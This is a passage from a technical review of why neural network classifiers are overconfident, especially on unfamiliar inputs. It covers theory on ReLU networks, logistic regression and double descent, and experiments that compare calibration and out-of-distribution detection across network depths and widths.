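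Stopping early can also reduce accuracy. Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had its lowest tabulated validation loss at epoch 50, but further training cut its error from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise engineers to monitor the error rather than the loss. This advice favours longer training and hence more confident networks. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits the loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the part that remains even after ideal recalibration. It shows that, in regularised logistic regression, minimising each one takes a different strength of regularisation. It recommends stopping when refinement error is lowest and correcting the calibration afterwards.

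Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the true class from 1 to, say, 0.95, and shares the rest among the other classes. In a two-class network the loss on each example is then lowest at a margin of 2.94, so larger logits no longer help. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) analysed this and other penalties on the logits of linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*. They found that the logits cluster around a finite target, and that the penalty's strength strongly affects the size of the weights but has little effect on accuracy. The target is chosen before training, though, and 0.95 would still be far too confident for the network that is right 73% of the time. Squared-error loss also has a finite target for each output, as Prieto and colleagues point out. Normalising the logits during training restricts their growth more directly.

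More training data reduces overconfidence in two ways. It makes the training set harder to fit perfectly, so more misclassified examples remain to limit the scale of the logits. It also usually raises test accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Spare capacity therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the network, and a network with ten times the parameters may have no more of it if the training set has also grown.

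### Overconfidence without a perfect fit

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that a classifier can be overconfident without fitting all its training data. They studied unregularised logistic regression under favourable conditions. The d input features are independent and normally distributed, and a logistic model with fixed true weights $w_\star$ generates the labels. The number of examples n is many times larger than d, and both grow together at a fixed ratio.

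Overconfidence then appears at every confidence level p between 0.5 and 1. For small d/n,

$$p - \mathbb{P}(Y=1 \mid \hat{f}(X)=p) \approx C_p\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0.$$

The cause is estimation error. The fitted weights $\hat{w}$ differ from the true ones in length and by an angle θ. Among inputs with a predicted logit of z, the true logit averages only

$$\frac{\lVert w_\star\rVert}{\lVert \hat{w}\rVert}\cos\theta \cdot z,$$

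and Bai and colleagues show that the factor in front of z is below 1. If it were 0.8, inputs with a predicted probability of 0.90 (a logit of 2.20) would have an average true logit of 1.76, or a probability of about 0.85. The true logits also scatter around that average, which lowers the actual frequency slightly further because the logistic curve flattens at high probabilities.

Simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples closely matched the theory behind the formula, and overconfidence increased with d/n. Bai and colleagues also fitted logistic regression to the pixels of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes, with 3,072 features per image. It was overconfident both on the true labels and on artificial labels drawn from a fitted logistic model. However, overconfidence is not mathematically inevitable. Bai and colleagues constructed a link function to replace the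 logistic curve that makes the classifier underconfident, but only for probabilities between about 0.50 and 0.51.

These results refute the idea that overconfidence requires a network large enough to memorise its training data, but they do not show that size is harmless. The error is proportional to d/n, so it roughly doubles if the number of parameters doubles while the data stay fixed, and is unchanged if both double. Bai and colleagues also note that when there are more parameters than examples and the data are separable, there is no finite unregularised solution, which makes the classifier clearly overconfident on noisy labels. Their theory adds a milder cause of overconfidence that operates below the interpolation threshold and leaves the capacity explanation in place above it.

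Applying the formula to neural networks takes some care, because adding a parameter in logistic regression means adding an input feature, whereas a wider network computes more features from the same image. The result also assumes no regularisation. Bai and colleagues expect a weight penalty to reduce the error as long as it doesn't distort the direction of the weights too much.

A model closer to a neural network suggests that calibration need not worsen steadily with size. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) studied a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, which let them add features without changing the inputs. With optimally tuned regularisation, calibration followed a pattern resembling double descent as the number of features grew. An alternative method, which averages predictions over many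 plausible settings of the last layer, was well calibrated even with more parameters than examples, but it classified less accurately.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) proposes a theory of when a language model's confidence in the meaning of its answers is calibrated. The theory's predictions do not explicitly depend on model size. In the settings the theory covers, measured calibration error did not correlate with the models' capability.

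## Theory: what networks predict on unfamiliar inputs, and whether size matters

Cross-entropy constrains a network's output only on its training examples. If a network is trained on animals, its prediction for an aeroplane depends on how its function happens to extend beyond those examples. For one large family of networks, a theorem describes how the function behaves far from the training data.

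### ReLU networks far from their data

A ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so its graph has two straight pieces. Fully connected, convolutional and residual layers only take weighted sums and add constants. A network that combines them with ReLU units therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant:

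$$f(x) = Vx + a.$$

The matrix V has one row per class, and both V and a change from region to region.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that these networks become arbitrarily confident as inputs grow. Take almost any input x and multiply it by an increasing factor α. If no region's V contains two identical rows, then

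$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k \, p_k(\alpha x) = 1.$$

The proof first shows that the ray αx eventually stays in one region. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it, and since there are only finitely many, the ray must settle in a last one. In that region the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j),$$

where $v_k$ is the row of V for class k. If the rows differ, the first term is zero only for exceptional directions x. Along any other ray, one class has the steepest logit, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, and its probability approaches 1.

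Here is an invented example with a single number as input. Class A lies around x = 1 and class B around x = 3. A network with two hidden units has a logit for B that exceeds the logit for A by

$$g(x) = -3 + 3\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-3).$$

| x | Logit gap | Prediction | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −3 | A | 0.953 |
| 1 | −3 | A | 0.953 |
| 2 | 0 | tie | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | B | 0.953 |
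| 5 | 5 | B | 0.993 |
| 10 | 10 | B | 0.99995 |

At x = 10 the network is more confident than at the centre of either class, so MSP wrongly ranks this input as more familiar than either centre. If the last coefficient were −4 instead of −2, the gap beyond x = 3 would be 6 − x. Confidence would then fall to 0.5 at x = 6 and rise again beyond it, now in favour of class A. Confidence would stay constant beyond x = 3 only if the coefficient were exactly −3.

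To the left of x = 1, both units are off and the output is constant. Both rows of V are then zero, and the theorem excludes identical rows. Hein and colleagues found it hard to imagine identical rows in a normally trained network except where its output is constant, as it is here. Even this exception is rare unless the network is tiny. In a single layer of units with random weights, each unit has a probability of one half of being off far along a given ray, so the probability that ten units are all off is about one in a thousand.

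Temperature scaling doesn't prevent the problem, because a gap between the logits that grows without limit still does so after division by T. Changing the architecture can prevent it. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network's probability for each of K classes approaches 1/K far from the training data, because its logits are weighted sums of bumps that are centred on the training examples and fade with distance. Both kinds of network use softmax and cross-entropy, so the difference comes from the function that produces the logits.

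### Entropy, variance and ensembles

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the result to other measures of uncertainty. They studied covariate shift rather than new classes, letting one feature grow while holding the rest fixed, because in settings such as hospitals a measurement may drift outside its usual range. Besides MSP, they considered the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes, and two measures of disagreement among several networks.

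All four measures converge to fixed values as the feature grows. Each network's logits eventually become linear in that feature, so its probabilities converge, and so does any continuous function of them. Ulmer and Cinà's proof assumes that V has no zero entries in the outermost region. This assumption fails, for example, where a decision boundary runs parallel to the feature's axis, and it failed at about 6.3% of the points they plotted for a two-dimensional example. If the assumption holds and no two logits have the same slope in the growing feature, MSP converges to 1.

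The fixed value can still reflect low confidence, however. Suppose that far from the data, three networks in an ensemble of five become certain of class A and two become certain of class B. Their average probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and a measure of disagreement stays high. The ensemble could still flag the input, although its uncertainty would no longer increase with distance. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot detect unfamiliar inputs reliably, a stronger claim than the theorem proves. In their plots, an ensemble trained to encourage differences among its members had smaller regions of constant certainty than an ordinary one.

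Both results depend on ReLU or similar piecewise linear units. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their result extends to GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that is common in language models. Many transformers also use layer normalisation, which divides activations by a measure of their spread and so is not piecewise linear.

### Size and distance

Depth, width and the number of parameters do not appear in either theorem. The network in the example has two hidden units, and its confidence approaches 1 just as the confidence of a network with a billion parameters would. The theorems therefore explain how even small networks can be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs, but they give no reason to expect larger networks to be more confident.

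Size could still affect how far out an input must be before confidence becomes extreme, because that distance depends on how steep the logits are. Spare capacity lets the logits grow during training, which would make them steeper on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

The theorems also concern inputs that can grow without limit, whereas a pixel's brightness has a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, and they measured how a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 behaves within that range.

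| Inputs | Mean MSP | AUROC against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 85.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 85.0% |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 82.7% |
| Noise altered to maximise confidence | 1.000 | 3.5% |

The network was less confident on ordinary unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and MSP detected them moderately well. Only noise that an optimiser had altered, by up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, behaved like the distant inputs in the theorem. The AUROC of 3.5% means that the network was nearly always more confident on this noise than on real CIFAR-10 images.

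Hein and colleagues also tested the theorem's construction by multiplying random noise images by an increasing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and ranged from 1.5 to 28.1 across four datasets. The scaled inputs are no longer valid images, but when their pixels were clipped back into range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. Keeping pixel values within the valid range therefore doesn't rule out extreme confidence. The clipped images are unusual, however, because at a factor of 8.1, clipping sets nearly nine in ten pixel values to the maximum, which leaves a bright image with scattered dark specks.

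They then trained a network to give every class the same probability on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. For CIFAR-10 the median factor increased to 45, and after clipping, only 3.4% of the images exceeded 95% confidence. The AUROC for house numbers rose from 85.0% to 98.1%, but for CIFAR-100, whose objects resemble those in CIFAR-10, it stayed at about 85%. The theorem applies to both networks, so it cannot explain why one detects house numbers so much better than the other.

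### Why softmax confidence is partly informative

Pearce and colleagues try to explain why MSP works as well as it does on images, given such theorems. They identify two tendencies of trained networks that lower their confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

One concerns the layout of the classes in the final layer. Let z be the vector of final-layer features and $w_k$ the weights that produce the logit of class k. Ignoring the constant term, the logit is

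$$w_k \cdot z = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert \cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between them. Pearce and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, a regularised cross-entropy loss is lowest when the weight vectors have equal lengths and are evenly spread, with the features of each class in a tight cluster along its own vector. This layout leaves a large low-confidence area between the clusters. Final-layer weights in several trained networks came fairly close to it.

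To test whether the layout matters, they trained a small convolutional network on three MNIST digits, with the final-layer weights either frozen in various arrangements or trained as usual. Accuracy was about 99.5% in all cases, but MSP detected pictures of clothing well only when the weights were evenly spread or trained. Accuracy did not indicate how well the network would detect unfamiliar inputs.

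The other tendency is that deep networks filter out whatever doesn't help to distinguish the training classes. An aeroplane has few of the features that separate cats from dogs, and seldom in the usual combination. Its feature vector z therefore tends to be shorter and less aligned with any class. With evenly spread weight vectors of length 1, and if all the classes except the top one have equal logits, Pearce and colleagues' model gives

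$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\left[-\lVert z\rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta_{\text{top}}\right)\right]}.$$

For ten classes, a vector z of length 10 that points exactly along its class vector has an MSP of 0.9999. Halving its length lowers the MSP to 0.966, halving its cosine with the class vector instead lowers it to 0.980, and halving both lowers it to 0.70. In this model, the length of z acts as a separate temperature for each input.

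Pearce and colleagues looked for this filtering across an entire input space. They trained a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, then gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence contained noisy but recognisable traces of the digits.

This explains why two-dimensional illustrations can mislead. A network with only two input features has almost nothing to filter out. With so few features, the obvious way to make an unfamiliar input is to magnify a familiar one, which is the case Hein and colleagues' theorem covers, but an unfamiliar photograph is rarely a magnified version of a training photograph. Pearce and colleagues also report that deeper networks filtered more strongly. This is evidence against the popular belief about large networks, but it is a single finding from a supporting experiment.

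### Where softmax confidence fails

Filtering can also discard the information that would show an input is unfamiliar. If an aeroplane and a cat produce the same final-layer features, no score computed from those features can distinguish them. Pearce and colleagues called this feature overlap and compared it with extrapolation, in which the features are unusual but confidence is high.

They trained an 18-layer residual network on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. They scored each input by the entropy of its softmax output, which did slightly better than MSP, and separately by the density of the training data's features around its own. They attributed the density score's improvement over entropy to extrapolation and ambiguous familiar inputs, and the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC to feature overlap.

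| Training data | AUROC from softmax entropy | Lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 3.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

On average, feature overlap harmed detection more than extrapolation did, but for the two simplest datasets extrapolation did more harm. The method probably also exaggerates the effect of overlap, since it counts every error in the density estimate as overlap. That estimate was a mixture of Gaussian distributions that Pearce and colleagues had to tune by hand.

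Overlap nearly disappeared in a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers or bean leaves. Softmax entropy then had a mean AUROC of 99.5%, and the density score was close to perfect. Detection may have been easy because those datasets differ so much from one another, but the result still suggests that detection depends heavily on which features a network has learned. A larger network might keep more of the features that distinguish an aeroplane from a cat, or it might discard more of them. These experiments did not compare networks of different sizes, so they don't show which happens.

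### Double descent

A theory of network size has to allow for the possibility that the effect of size changes direction as networks grow. In double descent, test error falls as a model gains parameters, rises towards the interpolation threshold and then falls again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent to about three decades before its revival in 2019, and notes that it also occurs in linear models and random forests.

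Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, worked out an exact case. There are D independent, normally distributed features, and the target is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance σ². A linear model uses only p of the features and fits n examples by least squares. If many solutions fit equally well, it takes the one with the shortest weight vector. Write $\beta_{\text{in}}$ for the true weights of the features it uses and $\beta_{\text{out}}$ for those it leaves out. The expected squared error on new data is

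$$
\begin{cases}
\left(\lVert\beta_{\text{out}}\rVert^2+\sigma^2\right)\left(1+\dfrac{p}{n-p-1}\right) & p \le n-2,\\[2ex]
\infty & n-1 \le p \le n+1,\\[1ex]
\lVert\beta_{\text{in}}\rVert^2\left(1-\dfrac{n}{p}\right)+\left(\lVert\beta_{\text{out}}\rVert^2+\sigma^2\right)\left(1+\dfrac{n}{p-n-1}\right) & p \ge n+2.
\end{cases}
$$

The features left out act as extra noise. When the number of features used, p, is close to the number of examples, n, the model has barely enough weights to fit every noisy training value exactly, and those weights may have to be very large. With many more features than examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, so the model can use small ones. The errors below are for randomly chosen features, with 40 examples, 100 features in total, true weights whose squares sum to 1, and a noise variance of 0.04.

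| Features used | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 30 | 3.21 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

Here error rises from the start, without a first descent. The largest model has the lowest error, but only because the signal is strong. With a noise variance of 1, using all 100 features would give an error of 2.28, compared with 2.00 for using none.

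### A risk for detecting unfamiliar inputs

Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues adapted this analysis to detection in *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). Their two-class classifier is $\hat f(x) = \phi(x \cdot \hat w)$, where φ is an increasing function, such as the sigmoid, that turns a logit into a probability. They fit the weights by least squares to noisy versions of the true logits of n familiar examples, again using p of the available features.

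They compare the classifier with an ideal reference, $f_{\text{OOD}}(x) = \phi(x \cdot w_{\text{OOD}})$, which is close to the best classifier on familiar inputs and close to 0.5 on unfamiliar ones. The OOD risk adds up the average squared differences on the two kinds of input:

$$R_{\text{OOD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\left[(\hat f - f_{\text{OOD}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}\left[(\hat f - f_{\text{OOD}})^2\right].$$

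Their theorem bounds the expected risk from both sides:

$$c\,B(n,p) \le \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{OOD}}] \le C\,B(n,p),$$

where c and C are positive constants. B(n, p) is the formula of Belkin and colleagues with $w_{\text{OOD}}$ in place of β and without the noise in the new target, so it is smaller by σ². The first version of Ben Ammar and colleagues' paper had n instead of p in the numerator of the fraction for p ≤ n − 2. The later version has p, as it should, because a model with no features has no weights to estimate.

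The bounds peak where the number of parameters is close to the number of examples. The very large weights near that point also produce large logits on unfamiliar inputs, which should make the classifier overconfident. The weights shrink again as the network grows further. Under this model, detection should be worst at an intermediate size and improve beyond it, whereas the popular belief is that it keeps getting worse. Ben Ammar and colleagues saw this kind of peak in a simulation with random ReLU features and in experiments with deep networks.

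### How far the prediction reaches

The theorem's lower bound cannot hold at the peak itself, where B is infinite. A sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, so each squared difference is at most 1 and the risk cannot exceed 2, but the bound would be infinite for any positive constant c. The expected squared error of the weights does become infinite, but as the weights grow, the sigmoid saturates and changes in the logits affect its output less and less. The analysis therefore makes a peak plausible for bounded outputs but does not prove that there is one.

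The formula also seems to assume that $w_{\text{OOD}}$ generated the training targets, but in the stated set-up $w_\star$, the weights of the best classifier, generates them. With fewer features than examples, the error should then include the squared distance between $w_\star$ and $w_{\text{OOD}}$ over the features in use, a term that no amount of familiar data would remove. The peak stays in the same place, but away from it the risk could be much higher than the formula gives.

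The reference classifier is a further restriction because it is linear before the sigmoid. Its output is 0.5 only where $x \cdot w_{\text{OOD}} = 0$, so it has low confidence on unfamiliar inputs only if they lie close to that plane. Real unfamiliar images may lie far from the plane on both sides, where even the reference would be confident.

A low OOD risk also doesn't guarantee a high AUROC. The version of the risk for several classes compares the classifier's MSPs with those of a reference. Suppose the reference gives familiar inputs an MSP of 0.99 and unfamiliar ones 0.50. A classifier that gives familiar inputs 0.70 and unfamiliar ones 0.60 has a risk of 0.094 and an AUROC of 100%. A second classifier gives 0.99 to familiar inputs, 0.50 to 70% of unfamiliar ones and 0.995 to the other 30%. Its risk is lower, at 0.074, but its AUROC is 70%.

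The predicted curve also depends on how the model grows and how it is trained. Belkin and colleagues show that if the most useful features are added first, the best model has no more features than examples. They also cite a result that optimal regularisation removes double descent. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent is no longer expected with common practices such as early stopping, and it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size.

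*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) locates the threshold for deep networks using effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. That number depends on training time as well as on width and depth, so the number of parameters alone doesn't determine the threshold. Ben Ammar and colleagues place an 18-layer residual network of standard width beyond the threshold in their CIFAR experiments. If their theory applies to that network, widening it should improve detection.

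## Controlled experiments: the same training at different depths and widths

The theory does not show how much size raises confidence in real networks or whether it worsens detection. To find out, researchers have trained the same architecture at several depths or widths. Most of these experiments measure either calibration on familiar data or the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Very few measure confidence on unfamiliar inputs, the subject of the second link.

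### Calibration on familiar images

Guo and colleagues began by comparing a 5-layer LeNet, a convolutional design from 1998, with a 110-layer residual network (ResNet), both trained on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

These two networks differ in much more than size, so Guo and colleagues also varied the size of a ResNet on CIFAR-100. They varied the depth with 64 filters in each convolutional layer, and separately varied the width, meaning the number of filters per layer, with the depth fixed at 14 layers. ECE rose substantially with both depth and width, even where the error rate fell. The smallest networks were already somewhat miscalibrated.

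How much network size matters seems to depend on the data. The table gives ECE for several of the networks. With stochastic depth, training skips some layers at random.

| Network | Layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 5 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| DenseNet | 40 | 3.3% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| Wide ResNet | 32 | 4.5% | 15.0% | 2.3% |
| ResNet, stochastic depth | 110 | 4.1% | 12.7% | 1.0% |
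| ResNet | 110 | 4.6% | 16.5% | 1.3% |

On CIFAR-100, with 450 training images per class, the ResNet's ECE was more than three times LeNet's. On CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images per class, their ECEs differed by 1.6 percentage points. A 152-layer ResNet trained on nearly 600,000 images of house numbers had an ECE of 0.44% and an error rate of 2%.

Dividing each network's logits by a single temperature removed most of the miscalibration on CIFAR-100 and left the 110-layer ResNet better calibrated than LeNet. Most of the ResNet's excess confidence on familiar images therefore came from the overall scale of its logits, which is the source of overconfidence least likely to harm the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

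### Regularisation and training time

Guo and colleagues studied two other changes that came with modern networks. Batch normalisation, which standardises the activations inside a network during training, raised the ECE of a 6-layer convolutional network at both low and high learning rates, while slightly improving its accuracy. In a 110-layer ResNet, increasing weight decay continued to lower ECE well beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy. An engineer who tunes weight decay for accuracy will therefore tend to choose too little for good calibration.

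By 2015 the best ImageNet models used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier ones, and many used batch normalisation. Comparing an old small network with a modern large one therefore mixes the effect of size with the effects of both changes.

Guo and colleagues' best-known training curve comes from the 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 250, test error and test NLL both dropped immediately. After that the NLL got worse, while the error fell from 29% to 27%. If this network's ECE of 12.7% is all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 86% at an accuracy of 73%. They concluded that the network had traded good probabilities for accuracy. The network stayed the same size throughout, so the curve shows an effect of training time but not whether extra capacity strengthens it.

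They wrote that high capacity and weak regularisation were closely related to miscalibration, but that they could not claim causality. This is perhaps too cautious for the depth and width series. If nothing else in the training changed, size caused the rise in ECE in that ResNet on that dataset. The series doesn't identify the mechanism, though, and it provides little evidence about other datasets or training methods. All of their tests used familiar data.

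### The gap between training and test error

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, proposed a simpler account of when networks are overconfident. They started from an inequality that always holds:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|.$$

They then made two empirical claims about networks trained with cross-entropy. ECE on the training set is usually close to zero, even early in training when the network still makes many errors there. And the difference between test and training ECE is usually no larger than the difference between test and training error. Together these give an approximate ceiling:

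$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \lesssim \bigl|\text{error}_{\text{test}} - \text{error}_{\text{train}}\bigr|.$$

The researchers trained networks to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million artificial images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a small vision transformer repeatedly on the same 10,000 images. During the first thousand or so batches, its test error was above 20%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.05 on both training and test images. As the network began to memorise its training images, its test error kept falling while its test ECE rose. By the end, it made almost no training errors, and its test ECE was close to its test error because it gave nearly every prediction a confidence near 1.

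When the same kind of network saw fresh images in every epoch, its test ECE stayed at or below 0.05. For several convolutional and other architectures trained on the small fixed set, the difference in calibration between training and test data stayed smaller than the difference in error throughout training. Carrell and colleagues don't claim that either pattern always holds.

The two training regimes differ in the amount of data, not in depth or width, so these experiments don't test the effect of size directly. But the ceiling helps explain how ECE can rise while error falls. If a small network has a training error of 40% and a test error of 45%, its ECE can be at most about 5%. A larger network that fits its training data perfectly and has a test error of 30% is more accurate, but its ECE could be as high as 30%.

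If an even larger network also fits its training data perfectly and cuts the test error to 22%, the ceiling on its ECE falls to 22%. On this account, increasing a network's size leaves more room for overconfidence only until the network can fit its training set. Beyond that point, larger networks have less room for overconfidence if they are more accurate. Their ECE may still rise, since it can be well below the ceiling. Guo and colleagues' ResNet with stochastic depth, for example, had an ECE of 12.7% and a test error of 27%. Carrell and colleagues argue that with unlimited training, the ECE of a network that fits its training data converges to its test error. The more accurate network would then end up with the lower ECE.

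### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) measured the second link directly in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*. They were studying a small add-on network for estimating uncertainty, but they also reported results for ordinary ImageNet ResNets with 50, 101, 152 and 200 layers. The unfamiliar inputs came from ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. As is usual for this dataset, they kept only the logits of 200 classes before applying softmax.

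All the ResNets were badly overconfident. Their mean MSP was higher on unfamiliar photographs than on familiar ones, the reverse of what detection requires. But as depth increased, mean confidence rose on familiar images and fell on unfamiliar ones. The area under the precision-recall curve, another summary of how well a score ranks the two groups, also improved, though even the best network did little better than chance.

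This result contradicts the second link, but it is weak evidence because of how ImageNet-O was built. The dataset contains only images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so any other network, whatever its size, would probably be less confident on them. Lu and colleagues also tested ensembles of up to 30 separately trained ResNet-50s, which detected the images less well than the deeper single networks did. This suggests that depth helped somewhat, but the separately trained ResNet-50s may still share many mistakes with the one used to select the images. There was also only one trained network at each depth, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the trend.

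Less direct evidence points the other way. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) measured how much of the space of possible images a network classifies with high confidence. The method takes a flat slice through that space and searches it for the image with the highest probability for a chosen class. If a slice with few dimensions is enough to reach 50%, confident regions must be extensive. In Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the required number of dimensions fell as the networks got wider. (One sentence in the paper draws the opposite conclusion about the size of the regions, apparently by mistake.)

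Wider networks thus seem to be confident in more places in input space, but an optimiser has to find those places, as it did for the altered noise in Hein and colleagues' experiments. A wide network could have many more such places than a narrow one and still be less confident on the unfamiliar photographs it is given in use. Pearce and colleagues found that deeper networks filter out more of what doesn't distinguish the training classes, which would favour lower confidence on such photographs.

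Little controlled evidence therefore supports or contradicts the second link. A convincing test would involve training several networks at each size and reporting mean MSP on familiar and unfamiliar images that were not selected using a network of one particular size.

### Detection at different sizes

*Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* reports that detection improves along with accuracy as networks grow. The experiment used ResNets trained on 500 ImageNet classes, with either 10 to 152 layers at a fixed width or 16 to 128 filters at a fixed depth of 18 layers. The unfamiliar inputs were photographs of places or of the remaining ImageNet classes. The experiment didn't measure calibration, so it can't show whether the larger networks were also more overconfident. Its description doesn't name the detection score, which may not have been MSP.

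Ben Ammar and colleagues ran a more detailed set of experiments to test their theorem that detection should be worst near the interpolation threshold. They trained a four-block convolutional network (CNN), a ResNet-18 and two transformers, ViT and Swin, on CIFAR-10 at many widths. The CNN and the ResNet had a base width of 1 to 128 filters (a standard ResNet-18 has 64) and trained for 4,000 epochs. To make double descent easier to see, they randomly swapped 20% of the training labels but kept the test labels clean. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

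In all four architectures, MSP's AUROC fell as width approached the interpolation threshold and recovered as the networks became wider still. Whether widening a network improves or worsens detection therefore depends on which widths are compared.

To test whether very wide networks are better than small ones, Ben Ammar and colleagues compared the widest network with the best one below the threshold. The table gives each network's MSP AUROC, with the small network first. The figures come from the paper's first version.

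| Unfamiliar images | CNN | ResNet-18 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 71.2 → 75.4 | 61.9 → 65.4 | 65.2 → 63.0 |
| SUN (scenes) | 76.1 → 75.1 | 71.2 → 75.8 | 58.8 → 67.9 | 66.3 → 64.9 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 76.0 → 74.6 | 71.2 → 75.5 | 59.0 → 67.7 | 66.3 → 64.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 71.6 → 71.8 | 70.9 → 75.9 | 56.6 → 64.8 | 64.2 → 63.6 |
| Textures | 70.8 → 74.8 | 68.0 → 72.8 | 49.7 → 63.5 | 67.7 → 70.3 |
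| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 66.2 → 72.1 | 65.8 → 74.9 | 49.1 → 60.3 | 52.8 → 58.2 |

The widest network did better in 17 of the 24 comparisons. The ResNet and Swin improved on every dataset, while the CNN and the ViT had mixed results. Gains reached 13.8 points, and no loss exceeded 2.2. But some losses were too consistent to be chance. On CIFAR-100, AUROC for the CNN and the ViT fell by about 2 points, while results varied by only 0.3 to 0.4 points between seeds.

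Accuracy followed a similar pattern. The ResNet and Swin were more accurate at large widths, the CNN was about equally accurate on both sides of the threshold, and the wide ViTs generalised poorly. This fits the earlier finding on ImageNet that detection tends to follow accuracy. Ben Ammar and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC but not average confidence, so we can't tell from their results whether the wide networks were more confident on unfamiliar images.

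### Different scores on the same networks

The effect of width also depends on the detection score. Ben Ammar and colleagues tested the maximum logit and the energy score, a smooth version of the maximum that combines all the logits. Both scores are computed without softmax, so they keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

| Network and unfamiliar images | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
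|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, SUN | 76.1 → 75.1 | 73.0 → 60.1 | 68.1 → 59.7 |
| CNN, Textures | 70.8 → 74.8 | 62.0 → 45.6 | 53.6 → 45.1 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 65.2 → 63.0 | 64.6 → 66.7 | 63.1 → 66.8 |
| ViT, SUN | 66.3 → 64.9 | 66.1 → 70.3 | 64.8 → 70.5 |

As the CNN widened, the maximum logit became 13 points worse at detecting scene photographs from SUN, while MSP barely changed. On textures, MSP improved but the maximum logit fell below 50%, so the widest CNN tended to give textures higher maximum logits than it gave familiar images.

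To see how this can happen, suppose a familiar image has logits of 8, 2 and 2, and a texture has logits of 10, 7 and 7. The texture has the higher maximum logit, but it exceeds the other two by only 3, compared with 6 for the familiar image, so the texture's MSP is lower (0.909 against 0.995). MSP ranks the two correctly because it doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, which is misleading here.

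As the ViT got wider, both logit scores improved on CIFAR-100 and SUN while MSP got worse, so the overall level of the logits seems to have become more useful. The widest ViT's logits therefore contained information about which images were unfamiliar that MSP did not use, and testing with MSP alone would have made widening look only harmful.

### Neural collapse

Ben Ammar and colleagues used neural collapse to explain why some architectures benefit from width and others do not. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described this pattern in 2020. It appears in the final layer of features when training continues after the network has fitted its training data. The features of each class contract towards their average, and the network approaches the evenly spread layout that Pearce and colleagues described, in which each class average lines up with that class's output weights.

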